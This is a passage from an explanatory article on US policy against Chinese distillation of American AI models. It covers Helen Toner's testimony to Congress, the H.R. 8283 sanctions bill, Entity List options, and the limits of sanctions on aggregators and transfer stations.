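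Toner therefore warns Congress against measures aimed only at distillation, which might restrict how US companies sell their products or take staff away from detecting Chinese use of AI for cyberattacks. By that standard, sharing information about proxy networks and fraudulent accounts is worthwhile, because scammers and hackers use them too. Sharing a template that a distiller uses to collect algebra solutions is harder to justify, and secretly altering answers has few uses against anyone but distillers.

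The argument rests on Toner's judgment that distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up with US ones. If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of the Chinese developers' strategy, a dedicated effort would be easier to justify. Anthropic's later figures for Alibaba show distillation on a larger scale than Toner could have known about, but they don't establish how much Chinese developers depend on it to keep up.

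### H.R. 8283

The House bill to list and sanction offenders is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on the day Toner testified, and in July Sokhansanj still described it as a proposal.

The government could already do some of this without a new law. Just Security recommends using the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, and issuing a new executive order under the president's existing emergency powers to impose sanctions. H.R. 8283 would add specific authority from Congress and a list devoted to distillation.

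Such a list could give aggregators their own reason to ask developers what they know. If sanctions prohibited US companies from doing business with Moonshot, for example, an aggregator would have to check whether Moonshot was a customer and could face penalties for serving it. But the check would find only customers who used their real names or left a trail, and a transfer station would still hide the rest. Sokhansanj suspects that sanctions would work better as punishment or as a foreign policy tool than as a way to stop distillation.
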